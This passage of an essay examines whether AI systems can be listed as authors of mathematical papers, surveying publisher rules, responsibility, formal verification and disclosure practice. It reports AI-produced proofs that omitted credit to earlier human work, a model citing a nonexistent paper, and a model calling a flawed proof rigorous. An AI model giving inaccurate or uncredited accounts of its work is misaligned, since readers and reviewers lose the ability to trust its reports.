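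OpenAI's point about honesty and Gowers's point about ownership can both be right without any AI being an author. The case for listing the model needs a further reason, and the most direct one is that a person who did the same work would have been listed. Hales may accept that reason, and so may the reader who told Harris that he saw no need to require human authors for OpenAI's ten results and that the declaration's position seemed "rather obsolete already".

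Williamson instead objects that the rule is unrealistic, which wouldn't make it wrong. Results with no human author are already circulating, and the declaration can't stop that. Journals can still refuse to publish them under an AI's name, though companies and individuals can post them elsewhere, as Alpöge did on X with the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture.

Journals that accept only human authors would still have to deal with these results when papers used them. A reader who favored such a restriction asked Harris whether citing the unit distance result in a paper would violate the declaration. Harris answered that it would depend on how the journal that published the result, if any did, identified the author. For now, mathematicians cite OpenAI, a company, rather than the model that found the proof.

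## Responsibility and the publishers' ban on AI authors

Nearly all journals with a policy on AI refuse to list an AI system as an author, and many adopted this rule years before a model could prove an important theorem. In the winter of 2022–2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers began naming it as a coauthor. One preprint on medical education had twelve authors, including ChatGPT. Hufton (2023), in *No artificial intelligence authors, for now*, explains that bylines like this prompted the new policies. Hufton edits the journal *Patterns*, whose publisher, Elsevier, banned AI authors that February. *Science* and *Nature* did much the same. One medical journal made its authors publish a correction removing "ChatGPT, OpenAI" from their byline, according to the University of Göttingen's *Can AI Be a Co-Author on a Research Paper?*

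Most journals settled on letting researchers use AI but not list it as an author. A few people took stronger positions. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* contrasts Jenkins and Lin, who thought an AI system could be an author if it contributed substantially, with Thorp, who thought researchers should not even use one to prepare a manuscript.

*AI Co-authorship in Academic Publishing* (So, 2025) cites a review that had found 104 works with AI authors by November 2023. It also cites a survey of leading journals in which 87% gave guidance on generative AI, and 98% of those prohibited AI authors. Its listed author, Rachel So, is an AI persona that researchers created to see how academic publishing would treat an AI author. A ban on AI authors is hard to enforce when an AI has a human-sounding name.

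### The rules in 2026

Many publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and good practice. COPE published its position on AI authorship on February 13, 2023, and had not revised it by late 2025. Its main reason for excluding AI tools is that they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). It adds that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements. The human authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including anything an AI tool produced.

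A commenter on Fortnow's *Authorship in the AI Age* noticed that a committee on ethics had given largely legal reasons against AI authorship. Legislators could make an AI system a legal entity, as they have done with companies, and it could then hold a license, but it would be much less clear that it could take moral responsibility.

The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's text on its page *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The London Mathematical Society wrote its own rule, which it updated in November 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars AI tools from authorship because they are "unable to be accountable for all aspects of the work". Authors may still use them to generate ideas and construct proofs if they declare it, but the editor and the society make the final decision on whether a particular use was appropriate. So the society's journals could in principle publish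 a proof that an AI found, but they could not list the AI as an author.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae* and many other mathematics journals, has made its wording stricter. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an earlier version of its policy, said that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", which left open the possibility that a later model might. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), dated August, lists assigning authorship or accountability to AI as not permitted.

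The same list includes using a language model to generate "core research reasoning without disclosure", which suggests that disclosure would make it acceptable. But in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, a September press release, the company says it still forbids some uses of AI, such as using it "to generate conclusions". A theorem is a conclusion and its proof is core reasoning, so it is unclear whether a Springer journal would accept a fully disclosed AI proof under a human name.

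Most mathematicians post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal publishes them, so arXiv's rule against AI authors affects more of them than any one journal's does. arXiv announced the rule in January 2023, reasoning that a computer program can't take responsibility for a paper's contents or agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers, reproduced the announcement.

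The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM, which publishes much of theoretical computer science, has the most detailed rule. Under ACM (2023), every author must meet three criteria:

- They are an identifiable human being.
- They have made substantial intellectual contributions to some part of the work.
- They take full responsibility for all of its content.

The first criterion allows pen names if ACM has accurate contact details, so Shalosh B. Ekhad might qualify as a pen name for Zeilberger, but not as the name of his computer. It excludes companies as well as models, because ACM doesn't permit collective authorship. Silicon Reckoner quotes a more recent version of the second criterion, which requires contributions to be "demonstrable" as well as substantial.

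*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) reports that by June 2026 ACM had stopped requiring authors to disclose AI help with writing. ACM still requires disclosure when AI helps with the research itself. It also still holds all named authors accountable for problematic content, whatever its source, according to the passage quoted in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference.

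Harris concluded from ACM's criteria that OpenAI would have to identify human authors if it wanted to publish any of its ten August results in an ACM journal. Each author must have made a substantial intellectual contribution. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, but that may not be enough, in which case nobody is eligible.

Pennock and colleagues recommend preventing this "no eligible authors" problem by involving people substantially from the beginning. If it is too late for that, someone could add to the research by auditing it or proposing another interpretation. In mathematics, they might simplify the proof and explain it, as nine mathematicians did for the unit distance result. Such work is useful whether or not anyone needs an author, but adding human labor merely to make a paper eligible would be much harder to defend.

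### What an author has to be able to do

"Responsibility" covers several duties, and an AI system is closer to managing some of them than others.

| Duty | AI system | Person who used it | Company that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch for correctness | Can check and explain a proof | Yes, if able to check it | Yes, through its staff |
| Correct or retract | Can revise when asked | Yes | Yes |
| Declare conflicts of interest | Can only produce the words | Yes | Yes |
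| Sign a license | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bear sanctions | No | Yes | Partly |

Models have improved most at vouching. In 2023, the *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, written by bioethics editors, already accepted that an AI tool might be able to explain how an article came about. A model can now often explain a proof better than the person who asked for it. But a mathematician who assures colleagues that a lemma is right loses some of their trust if it turns out to be wrong. The system that told Bui-Thanh a proof was rigorous faced no such risk.

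The user can't always vouch for the paper either. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ghostwriters don't qualify as authors because they can't verify that the article's content is valid. Similarly, someone who prompts a model but can't follow the resulting proof can't verify it.

A paper may need correction long after publication. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890. Claude revised its own paper on the zeros of the zeta function only when people asked for changes, and that version of Claude will probably not be available in eleven years. A company can remain responsible for corrections after it retires the model, as long as the company survives. Journals also have reason to want a lasting contact, because COPE's 2025 guidelines call for retraction when accountability is uncertain, according to Library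 Learning Space (2025). A paper that nobody answers for could therefore be retracted even if its theorem is true.

A model can write "the author declares no conflicts of interest", but it may lack the information to verify this. The most obvious conflict is its maker's commercial interest. That interest can't make a valid proof invalid, but it may affect what the company claims about how new the result is or how little help the model had.

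Only a legal person can sign a license, and if a model wrote all of a paper's text, there may be no US copyright for anyone to license to the journal. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The US Copyright Office also reserves copyright for "the fruits of intellectual labor" of a human mind, words that AFS, the American Foundry Society, quotes in its own ban on AI authors. People can still own what they wrote themselves in a paper produced with AI. This doesn't affect who can use a theorem, because copyright protects the wording of a proof and not the mathematics.

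Accepting sanctions is the hardest duty to transfer to a machine. The Decoder reports that arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output. Afterwards, their new submissions must pass peer review first. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as "Here is a 200-word summary". arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the threshold was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". ACM can reject a paper, impose further penalties or retract the paper after publication.

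Banning Claude for a year would make little sense. The ban would not affect the model that wrote the bad paper, but it would prevent careful mathematicians who had listed Claude on other papers from posting them. One of Harris's readers argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can affect whoever is held accountable, and that a company wanting credit for its software's good results should accept liability for the bad ones. Companies do have money and a reputation to lose, but a year without arXiv would probably hurt a young mathematician looking for a job much more than it would hurt OpenAI.

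### Whether human authors meet the standard

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that COPE's reason would exclude too many people. He agrees that an AI system can't answer for a paper but points out that many human coauthors can't either. In a large medical study, the person who analyzed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody understands both the overall argument and all the parts it depends on.

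Levy sees three options for journals. They could stop requiring authors to take responsibility, in which case they might have to accept that some AI systems already qualify as authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly and move many people into a lesser category he calls "authorship-lite". Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers the third option the least disruptive, and it would still exclude AI, because a model can't take responsibility even for its own part.

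His objection is weaker in mathematics, where joint papers have few authors and each author could usually work through the whole argument. But mathematicians sometimes divide responsibility too, as when John Koch signed only one part of the four-color proof. ACM's policy is also less strict than its third criterion suggests, since it adds that "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable".

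The bioethics editors admitted a different weakness, that the usual argument may seem to settle the matter "by sheer stipulation", because those who make it accept that an AI might write as well as a person but then reserve authorship for members of the moral community. Pennock and colleagues defend this requirement as useful because there has to be a person who can be held responsible when an analysis is flawed or someone suspects fabrication.

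They compare an AI system to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent is responsible for the damage because they had a duty to supervise the child. This is a good argument for having a responsible person behind every AI-assisted paper, but a weaker one about authorship, because the parent didn't break the plate. Similarly, the person who answers for a proof need not be the one who found it.

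*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* is a small example of how a person can accept responsibility for a text without writing most of it. An AI wrote most of the post in about an hour, working from a detailed prompt and several rounds of revision. The person who published it, a general co-chair of an ACM conference, takes full responsibility for the content.

The publishers' reason therefore supports requiring a responsible human but doesn't show that an AI system can't do the intellectual work of an author. Excluding AI also depends on keeping the custom that everyone named in the byline both gets credit and takes responsibility. Publishers have good practical reasons to keep it, since they and their readers then know whom to contact.

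### Proofs that a computer has checked

Gowers imagines a future in which this contact is unnecessary because an autonomous AI both solves problems and formalizes its proofs. There would then be no serious doubt that the proofs were correct, and Gowers concludes that there would be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for".

A successful check in Lean shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, provided the small program that does the checking is sound. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can see whether someone has added an assumption. A check would have caught the misprint in Bui-Thanh's companion paper. Readers can run the check themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the proof.

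They do have to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone enters Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so this claim is false. A model asked to prove or disprove it could return a one-line disproof that Lean would correctly accept. The person who typed the claim had forgotten to require *x*, *y* and *z* to be positive.

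Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The equation (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* then fails for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, because the left side is 0 + 3. Experienced users know about this, but a statement in current research may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the statement means. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof, and for the Riemann hypothesis the statement and definitions are a tiny part of the code.

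Gowers thinks this gap between formal and human mathematics has become less of a problem since the Leiden conference. He recently used Harmonic's system Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. This shows how easy formalization has become, but someone who can't read Lean can't directly check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new, because it doesn't search the literature. It would have accepted a correct formal proof of Bui-Thanh's improved bound even though the bound was already in print.

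The check also doesn't show whose ideas the proof used. The code records which earlier formal results it relies on, but the strategy might come from a paper that nobody has formalized or cited. Gowers strongly favors trying to credit such ideas for now, and thinks models may become better at revealing their sources.

Anyone who publishes a formally verified proof as a new theorem therefore still makes claims that could be wrong. AI systems can help check all of them, by comparing a formal statement with the original or searching for earlier work. If they eventually do this better than people, a possibility Gowers's example raises, the only human duties left might be running the archive and handling complaints, and nobody would call the person who did that the author.

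In that world COPE's objection to an AI author would also be much weaker, because an author would have so little to answer for. But readers would have less use for a byline too. They would need only a note identifying the system that produced the proof and who maintains the archive.

### A coauthor with no responsibility

The reader of Harris's newsletter proposed that ACM change its guidelines to allow AI coauthors that have no responsibility for the paper. The human authors would still be responsible for all of it.

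This solves the problem of whom to hold responsible, but not the problem of consent. Many journals require every author to approve the paper, and Pennock and colleagues argue that only an autonomous moral agent, choosing according to its own values, can validly do so. A model can write that it approves, but if it objected, the user could prompt it again. Consent protects people from unwanted association with a paper. When arXiv announced its one-year bans, some researchers worried that people would abuse them by falsely listing others as coauthors. A model doesn't need this protection, so journals could perhaps waive the requirement, but only by treating the AI as a different kind of author.

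Mathematicians can already use the acknowledgments to credit contributors who don't answer for the result. Moving the AI to the byline would mainly put its name into citations and databases. One advantage is that a reference to the eigenweights paper would no longer suggest that Tony Feng had worked out the mathematics himself. But every citation would also include the name of a commercial product, and readers couldn't tell from the name alone whether the model had found the proof or repaired one lemma.

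Levy's "authorship-lite" would be a more honest version of the same idea, since readers would know from the label that these contributors don't vouch for the whole paper. Human specialists could use it too. But databases would have to keep it separate from full authorship, or the distinction would be lost as soon as someone cited the paper.

### Authors who have died

ACM already allows some authors who can't answer for their work. If an author dies or becomes incapacitated before publication, the others may keep the name on the paper with permission from the estate or next of kin. A dead author can't correct a mistake or be penalized by a ban. If ACM can make this exception, it seems fair to ask why it can't make one for a machine.

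The exception applies only to people who met the criteria for authorship, which include taking responsibility. An author who finished a paper and died while it was under review had accepted that duty but could no longer carry it out, whereas a model never accepts it.

This reply works less well for someone who died halfway through the project. That person never saw the final text and can't have accepted responsibility for all of it, so keeping their name on the paper means relaxing the rule. The likely motive is fairness, since a mathematician's reputation survives them and leaving the name off would deny them credit for their work.

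A company could give permission on behalf of its model, as an estate does for a dead author. But an estate looks after the interests of someone who had a claim to recognition, while the company would be granting permission to credit its own product. Authors also rarely die before publication, so the exception for them barely changes what readers can infer from a byline, but regularly listing models would change it a great deal.

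## Intention, understanding and the human work behind a proof

If a company agreed to answer for everything its model wrote, publishers would lose their main reason for refusing AI authors, but other reasons would remain. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, thinks an author has to intend to be one. Other mathematicians want authors to understand their own proofs, or worry that crediting a machine hides the people whose ideas it used.

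### Falling blocks

In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris imagines a gigantic pile of blocks that falls over and happens to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that the pile would not be the author, because an author must have "the intention of being an author". He then asks whether the autonomous AI that Gowers predicts would have intentions, and why it would intend to be a mathematician rather than a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer.

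The blocks are not much like an AI system that searches for a proof. They land where they do for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and would have fallen the same way if the result had been gibberish. If 100 blocks each showed one of 26 letters at random, they would spell a particular line of text about once in 10¹⁴¹ falls. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof finds proofs much more reliably because it works in a loop. As Pantsar describes in *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, a language model suggests steps, Lean tests them, and the model is trained on the steps that pass. DeepMind's later agent Aletheia also looks for errors in its proposed proofs and revises them. Both systems keep a step because it seems correct, which is roughly why a person would keep it.

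This doesn't show that either system intends anything. McCune's program EQP also searched for a proof, and nobody supposed that it wanted to solve the Robbins problem. But the blocks neither search for a proof nor intend to be an author, so we can't tell from the example which of the two an author needs.

George Dantzig's case separates the two. In 1939, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he solved two open problems in statistics that he had copied from a blackboard, assuming they were homework. He didn't know there was anything to publish until his professor told him, yet the proofs were clearly his. He could agree to become an author once he found out, which a model can't meaningfully do. On this reading, Harris's condition is close to the consent that the mathematical societies' codes already require.

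Harris may want more than consent, since his question about the ballet dancer is about having one's own purposes. Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis because someone asked it to. Students often work on problems their advisers choose, as Bui-Thanh's did, but they have decided to study mathematics and can leave. This difference is real, but it has little to do with where a proof came from, which is what readers usually want to learn from a byline. Harris notes that intentions raise the problem of free will, but he makes a joke about Silicon Valley and leaves the problem unresolved.

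The proof in the blocks also has no human author. If a passer-by noticed it, checked it and sent it to a journal, it would be most accurate to say that the passer-by had found the proof in a pile of blocks, and odd to say that they had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### A choice that could go the other way

Harris thinks reason alone can't settle who counts as an author, so he calls his own analysis "beside the point" and doesn't base his case on intention. He draws on Foucault's essay to argue that authorship is a social convention. If it is, people have to decide who counts as an author politically, according to their values. Foucault wrote that in mathematics an author's name had become little more than a label for theorems.

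His other evidence comes from the historian Peter Galison, who studied authorship in particle physics. In the 1960s, identifiable physicists led the collaborations. By the 1990s, they had grown so large and international that no single group could command one. Physicists had to invent rules for their bylines, and the team behind Stanford's SLD detector did so several years before it measured anything. Its 1988 policy made every physicist in the collaboration an author of every physics paper, but added the engineers to the first paper only, even though later papers relied on the same detector.

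If Harris is right, nobody can show by logic alone that a model must be an author because it did the work, or that it can't be one because it is a machine. Mathematicians could decide to admit AI authors, just as the SLD team decided to admit engineers. Harris accepts this, calling the view he attributes to Gowers and Hales "a perfectly valid answer" although he opposes it.

Some conventions are still better than others. The SLD rule made sense because nobody could separate one physicist's contribution from another's, and it would make less sense for a two-person paper in number theory. Journals can count Tony Feng as the eigenweights paper's author, but that doesn't make him the one who found the proof. A community that chooses human-only bylines therefore needs another way to tell readers where the mathematics came from.

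It also depends on people following the rule. Harris considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles, partly to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics, though he knew he couldn't enforce this. He told Hales, who called the idea irresponsible and suggested that such an example could eventually lead to collapsing bridges and crashing airplanes. A journal has more power to enforce a rule than Harris does, but only over the bylines of the papers it publishes.

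### What authors should understand

*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. On that view, a paper whose authors can't follow their own proof fails to meet that goal, even if the theorem is true.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has turned this into a norm for authors. OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from an internal model. More than 600 people replied when the group asked mathematicians for their views.

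AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that one of the field's most important norms is that authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The mathematical societies' codes don't explicitly say that authors must understand the argument, but AGMAI points out that someone can now prompt a model to produce an argument they can't follow.

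If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the group asks the AI lab to do the following:

- Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.
- Have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction.
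- Deposit the result in a repository that no AI lab controls.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
- Formalize the proof as far as possible.
- Explain how the lab chose the problem and, for a large release, how many comparable problems the models failed to solve.
- Help pay for people to understand the result, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding how to spend the money.

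Before giving this advice, AGMAI says it would prefer that labs stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use. If nobody understands a proof, nobody meets AGMAI's norm about understanding, and the lab would have to release the proof without an author in the traditional sense.

Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October asked for slightly less. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large groups could specify each person's role, as laboratory sciences do. If the roles aren't clearly distinguished, the authors should "collectively understand a paper at a granular level". "Collectively" seems to allow each author to understand only some of the details, as long as together they understand all of them.

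### The expert talk

Understanding is hard to inspect, so *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) proposes a practical test: authors should be able to convince others that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. If they can't, Tao thinks nobody should publish it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified". By this standard, the Lean code that proves the Riemann hypothesis is not enough by itself.

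Tao's reason is that after a problem is solved, people still need to verify the solution, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and eventually include it in the standard theory that students learn. These goals used to advance together, because a person who solved a hard problem usually learned something worth teaching. AI can speed up the solving and checking without speeding up the rest. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs.

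Tao finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written mathematics close to flawless, but says it often dwells on trivial steps, hurries past the most interesting ones and fails to relate the result to earlier work. He expects this to improve, and there is evidence that AI explanations can already satisfy experts. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, referees judged the correctness and exposition of solutions from four AI systems, which used models available in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

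Tao also thinks an explanation can be too polished. When people write up a proof, their writing often shows which parts they found difficult, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. A model may produce a smoother text that teaches less, and readers see little of the model's false starts.

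Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, is less worried about that last problem. He points out that mathematicians judge a proof by whether its steps are valid, and know very little about how human mathematicians think either. He is right about correctness, but Tao is asking for more than that. A speaker who can describe the dead ends helps listeners solve the next problem.

Asking several models to check each other doesn't replace a person who understands the proof. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time. Their agreement isn't enough for him to accept the argument, because the models' errors are not independent.

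If the test judged only the quality of the talk, a model might well pass it for some results, which would be an argument for AI authorship. Tao rules this out by requiring a human who can explain the proof. His requirement makes sense if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, even when a model can explain the proof well. Such a model makes the requirement easier to meet, because a mathematician can learn the proof from it and then give the talk.

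But this also means that we can't use the test to decide who deserves credit for the proof. The nine mathematicians who explained OpenAI's unit distance proof could presumably give an excellent talk about it, but none of them found it. Someone who bought a finished paper and studied it thoroughly, as in theHigherGeometer's quotation from Giovanni Mongardi, could also pass, at least until it came to attribution. Tao presents his test as a way to decide whether a result is ready to publish, and it is a good test for that purpose.

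### The people behind the machine's ideas

The Leiden Declaration's authorship clause warns that AI can obscure the human labor behind a result. The ten results OpenAI announced in August are a clear example. The announcement originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

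One of these results improved the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions, such as 1,000. The proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. Miller told the magazine that the omissions seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. The day a friend showed him the results, Miller complained in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI "seriously underperforms (to put it diplomatically)" at citing other scholars, despite its respectful words about the Leiden Declaration.

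The other result concerned groups, which are collections of objects that combine according to certain rules, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler groups can approximate it well. OpenAI's model found that at least one is not. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who cowrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

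Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result at first. When he examined it as he would a human's paper, he found it less novel than it had seemed. Unlike Miller, who complained about the proof itself, he complained mainly about the announcement. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for making the result sound as impressive as possible.

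OpenAI replied that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", promised small updates to the paper and changed the announcement. Correcting citations after complaints is normal in mathematics. But the original claim about a decade without progress had already helped to promote the results as breakthroughs, and a later correction rarely gets as much attention.

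Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether the model learned Miller's argument in training or rediscovered it. The difference matters for an accusation of plagiarism. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician and a member of AGMAI, told Scientific American in May that the unit distance proof also contained ideas very similar to uncredited ones in the literature. She said this would be "professional malpractice" by a human who knew the earlier results. AGMAI's rule requires the citation in either case, so nobody has to determine whether a model learned an argument in training.

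It is less obvious that a human byline would have helped Miller. Papers normally credit earlier ideas in citations, not in the byline. Bui-Thanh and his students signed their paper and still missed earlier work that contained much of it. A named mathematician has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to search carefully, but so does a company. The citation failures are a much better argument for thorough literature searches than for keeping AI off the byline.

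Someone has to do those searches. In September, Thom and two colleagues wrote that nobody should shift the effort of presenting and verifying AI-assisted results onto the scientific community. Alfes and colleagues asked for careful checks of earlier work. In August, after the announcement, Miller and Fournier-Facio did some of this checking for OpenAI.

People may also have contributed to the model itself. Harris suspects that mathematicians are deeply involved in training AI systems and that companies keep the extent of this secret. Tony Feng, who has trained models, told him that people overestimate this involvement. According to Feng, most academics who work with AI companies only give feedback or collaborate on side projects, and he didn't teach the models his own expertise. If he is right, most of the hidden mathematical work behind a model is in the published literature. Tao similarly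 describes the training data as the product of centuries of people building and rebuilding mathematical theories. A paper can't cite all of that work, but it can cite the particular argument its proof depends on.

### Credit for the person who explains it

Gowers proposes giving most of the credit to whoever digests an AI's proof and explains it to others. This would reward the work that Tao's test requires. Gowers suggests that research mathematicians might eventually choose from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about what they find. Tao also wants less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and building the standard theory.

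Harvard CMSA recommends that departments recognize exposition when they hire and promote people. It says that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution. It also recommends that a paper using a theorem cite whichever references will help the reader most, which may be a later explanation rather than the original proof. Citations count in careers, so this would give people who write explanations a more concrete reward than gratitude.

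It could also mislead people about who found the proof. If everyone cites one mathematician's clear account, readers may come to assume that this mathematician discovered the theorem. The textbook-style credit that Gowers has in mind avoids this confusion by treating the explainer as author of the explanation, not as discoverer of the theorem.

It is uncertain how long people will be needed for this work. Gowers wonders whether a future version of ChatGPT could talk to a reader about their tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for them. He thinks something important would be lost if everyone learned mathematics privately, because mathematics would no longer be a collective endeavor. A person who explains a proof to colleagues helps keep a community going, and that would be worth rewarding even if a model wrote clearer prose.

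Pantsar would require a human author even when people contributed very little, so that someone is accountable and can explain the paper when needed. The title would describe what the AI did, so that readers still know where the proof came from. He wrote these guidelines soon after AlphaProof's success at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, when a system that could prove new theorems by itself was still hypothetical.

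| What the AI did | Words in the title |
|---|---|
| Filled in routine parts of a proof | None, or "an AI-assisted proof" if the use was extensive |
| Found a new proof of a known theorem | "an AI-generated proof" |
| Proved an existing conjecture | "an AI-generated proof" |
| Proposed a new theorem and proved it | "an AI-generated theorem and proof" |

Reference lists usually include a paper's title but not its abstract or acknowledgments, so this label would have solved the problem with citations of Feng's eigenweights paper. The human author would be a guarantor and guide, much like Gowers's explainer, as long as they understood the proof.

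The labels work less well when people and models both contribute. Alpöge set the direction for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude outpaced him, so "AI-generated" leaves out his part and "AI-assisted" understates Claude's. Pantsar leaves it to mathematicians to decide what counts as extensive use. A label also can't replace a citation. OpenAI could accurately have titled its ball-packing result "an AI-generated proof", but the references would still have omitted Miller.

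## What an AI acknowledgment should say

Pantsar's suggested labels would add two or three words about the AI to a paper's title. A passage elsewhere in the paper can give much more detail, but its author has to decide what to record, where to put it and what to call it. Mathematicians have tried several forms since late 2025, some much more informative than others.

### Labels for human and AI text

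*Extremal Descendant Integrals on Moduli Spaces of Curves* (Schmitt, 2025) marks who wrote each passage. Text by Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, has a blue bar in the margin or an underline, while text from an AI system has an orange-brown bar.

The paper is about numbers that geometers calculate from a list of *n* whole numbers with a fixed total. Schmitt asked which lists give the largest and smallest values. In the simplest case the total is *n* − 3, and the formula is

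D(e₁, …, eₙ) = (n − 3)! / (e₁! e₂! ⋯ eₙ!)

With *n* = 6, the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, while 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1. Claude found this pattern while helping Schmitt set up a computer search. Schmitt conjectured that lists with entries as equal as possible always give the largest value, even in cases with no such formula. GPT-5 proved this by showing that moving one unit from one entry to another that is at least two smaller never lowers the value. Gemini 3 Pro proved the result about the smallest value.

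Schmitt printed both proofs almost unchanged so that readers could judge how well the models write. A note explains that, in a side remark, GPT-5 had given a wrong version of the formula above. For the second list, that version would give 0.4 instead of 1.

In an appendix, Schmitt describes the whole process, links to many of the conversations and reports failures as well as successes. At least one model cited a paper that doesn't exist. The AI subscriptions cost $140 a month in total. Schmitt also had AI systems check part of the argument in Lean. This took about a day, although Schmitt had never used Lean and didn't edit any of the code.

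The labels themselves probably require less effort than this. Schmitt doesn't report how long they took, but links to three conversations with Claude about creating the LaTeX commands for them. Other authors can now download those commands, but they would still have to keep track of who wrote what. That was fairly easy here because Schmitt didn't edit the models' proofs. Someone who revised a model's draft ten times would have to classify sentences that were partly their own.

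A more serious limitation is that the labels show who chose the words, not who had the idea. Schmitt's paper includes a second version of the argument, and Schmitt wrote part of it, the proof that the numbers satisfy a certain inequality, without AI. That proof counts as human text, but the strategy of using the inequality came from GPT-5. Readers can learn this from the rest of the paper, but not from the label.

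### Naming the tool or naming the job

*Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof 2026), an MIT mathematician's guide for students, tells them to check AI output in full detail and rewrite it in their own way. Authors who follow this advice would have almost nothing to mark in orange, even if a model had supplied most of the mathematics, so they need to identify which results came from the model.

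Etingof recommends that anyone who uses AI for "creative tasks" say in the acknowledgments which models they used and exactly what each one did. The recommendation sensibly leaves out help with typos. He also wants authors to find and cite the original sources behind a model's output, and points out that nobody puts Google in their references. An author who thanks Claude for an argument should still cite the paper the argument came from.

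He assures students that they will have "full credit" for their results even if AI helped with some proofs. That is reasonable when the student directed the project and AI filled in a few steps, but it would be misleading for a paper like Tony Feng's on eigenweights, where an AI agent produced all the mathematics.

The Leiden Declaration recommends a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section. This would cover language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software together, so authors wouldn't have to decide whether to treat Claude as software, like Maple, or as a colleague. The declaration leaves the form open but asks authors to state explicitly when they couldn't satisfactorily trace the sources of a result. Few authors would think to include this statement, and it is valuable when a model has produced an argument without references.

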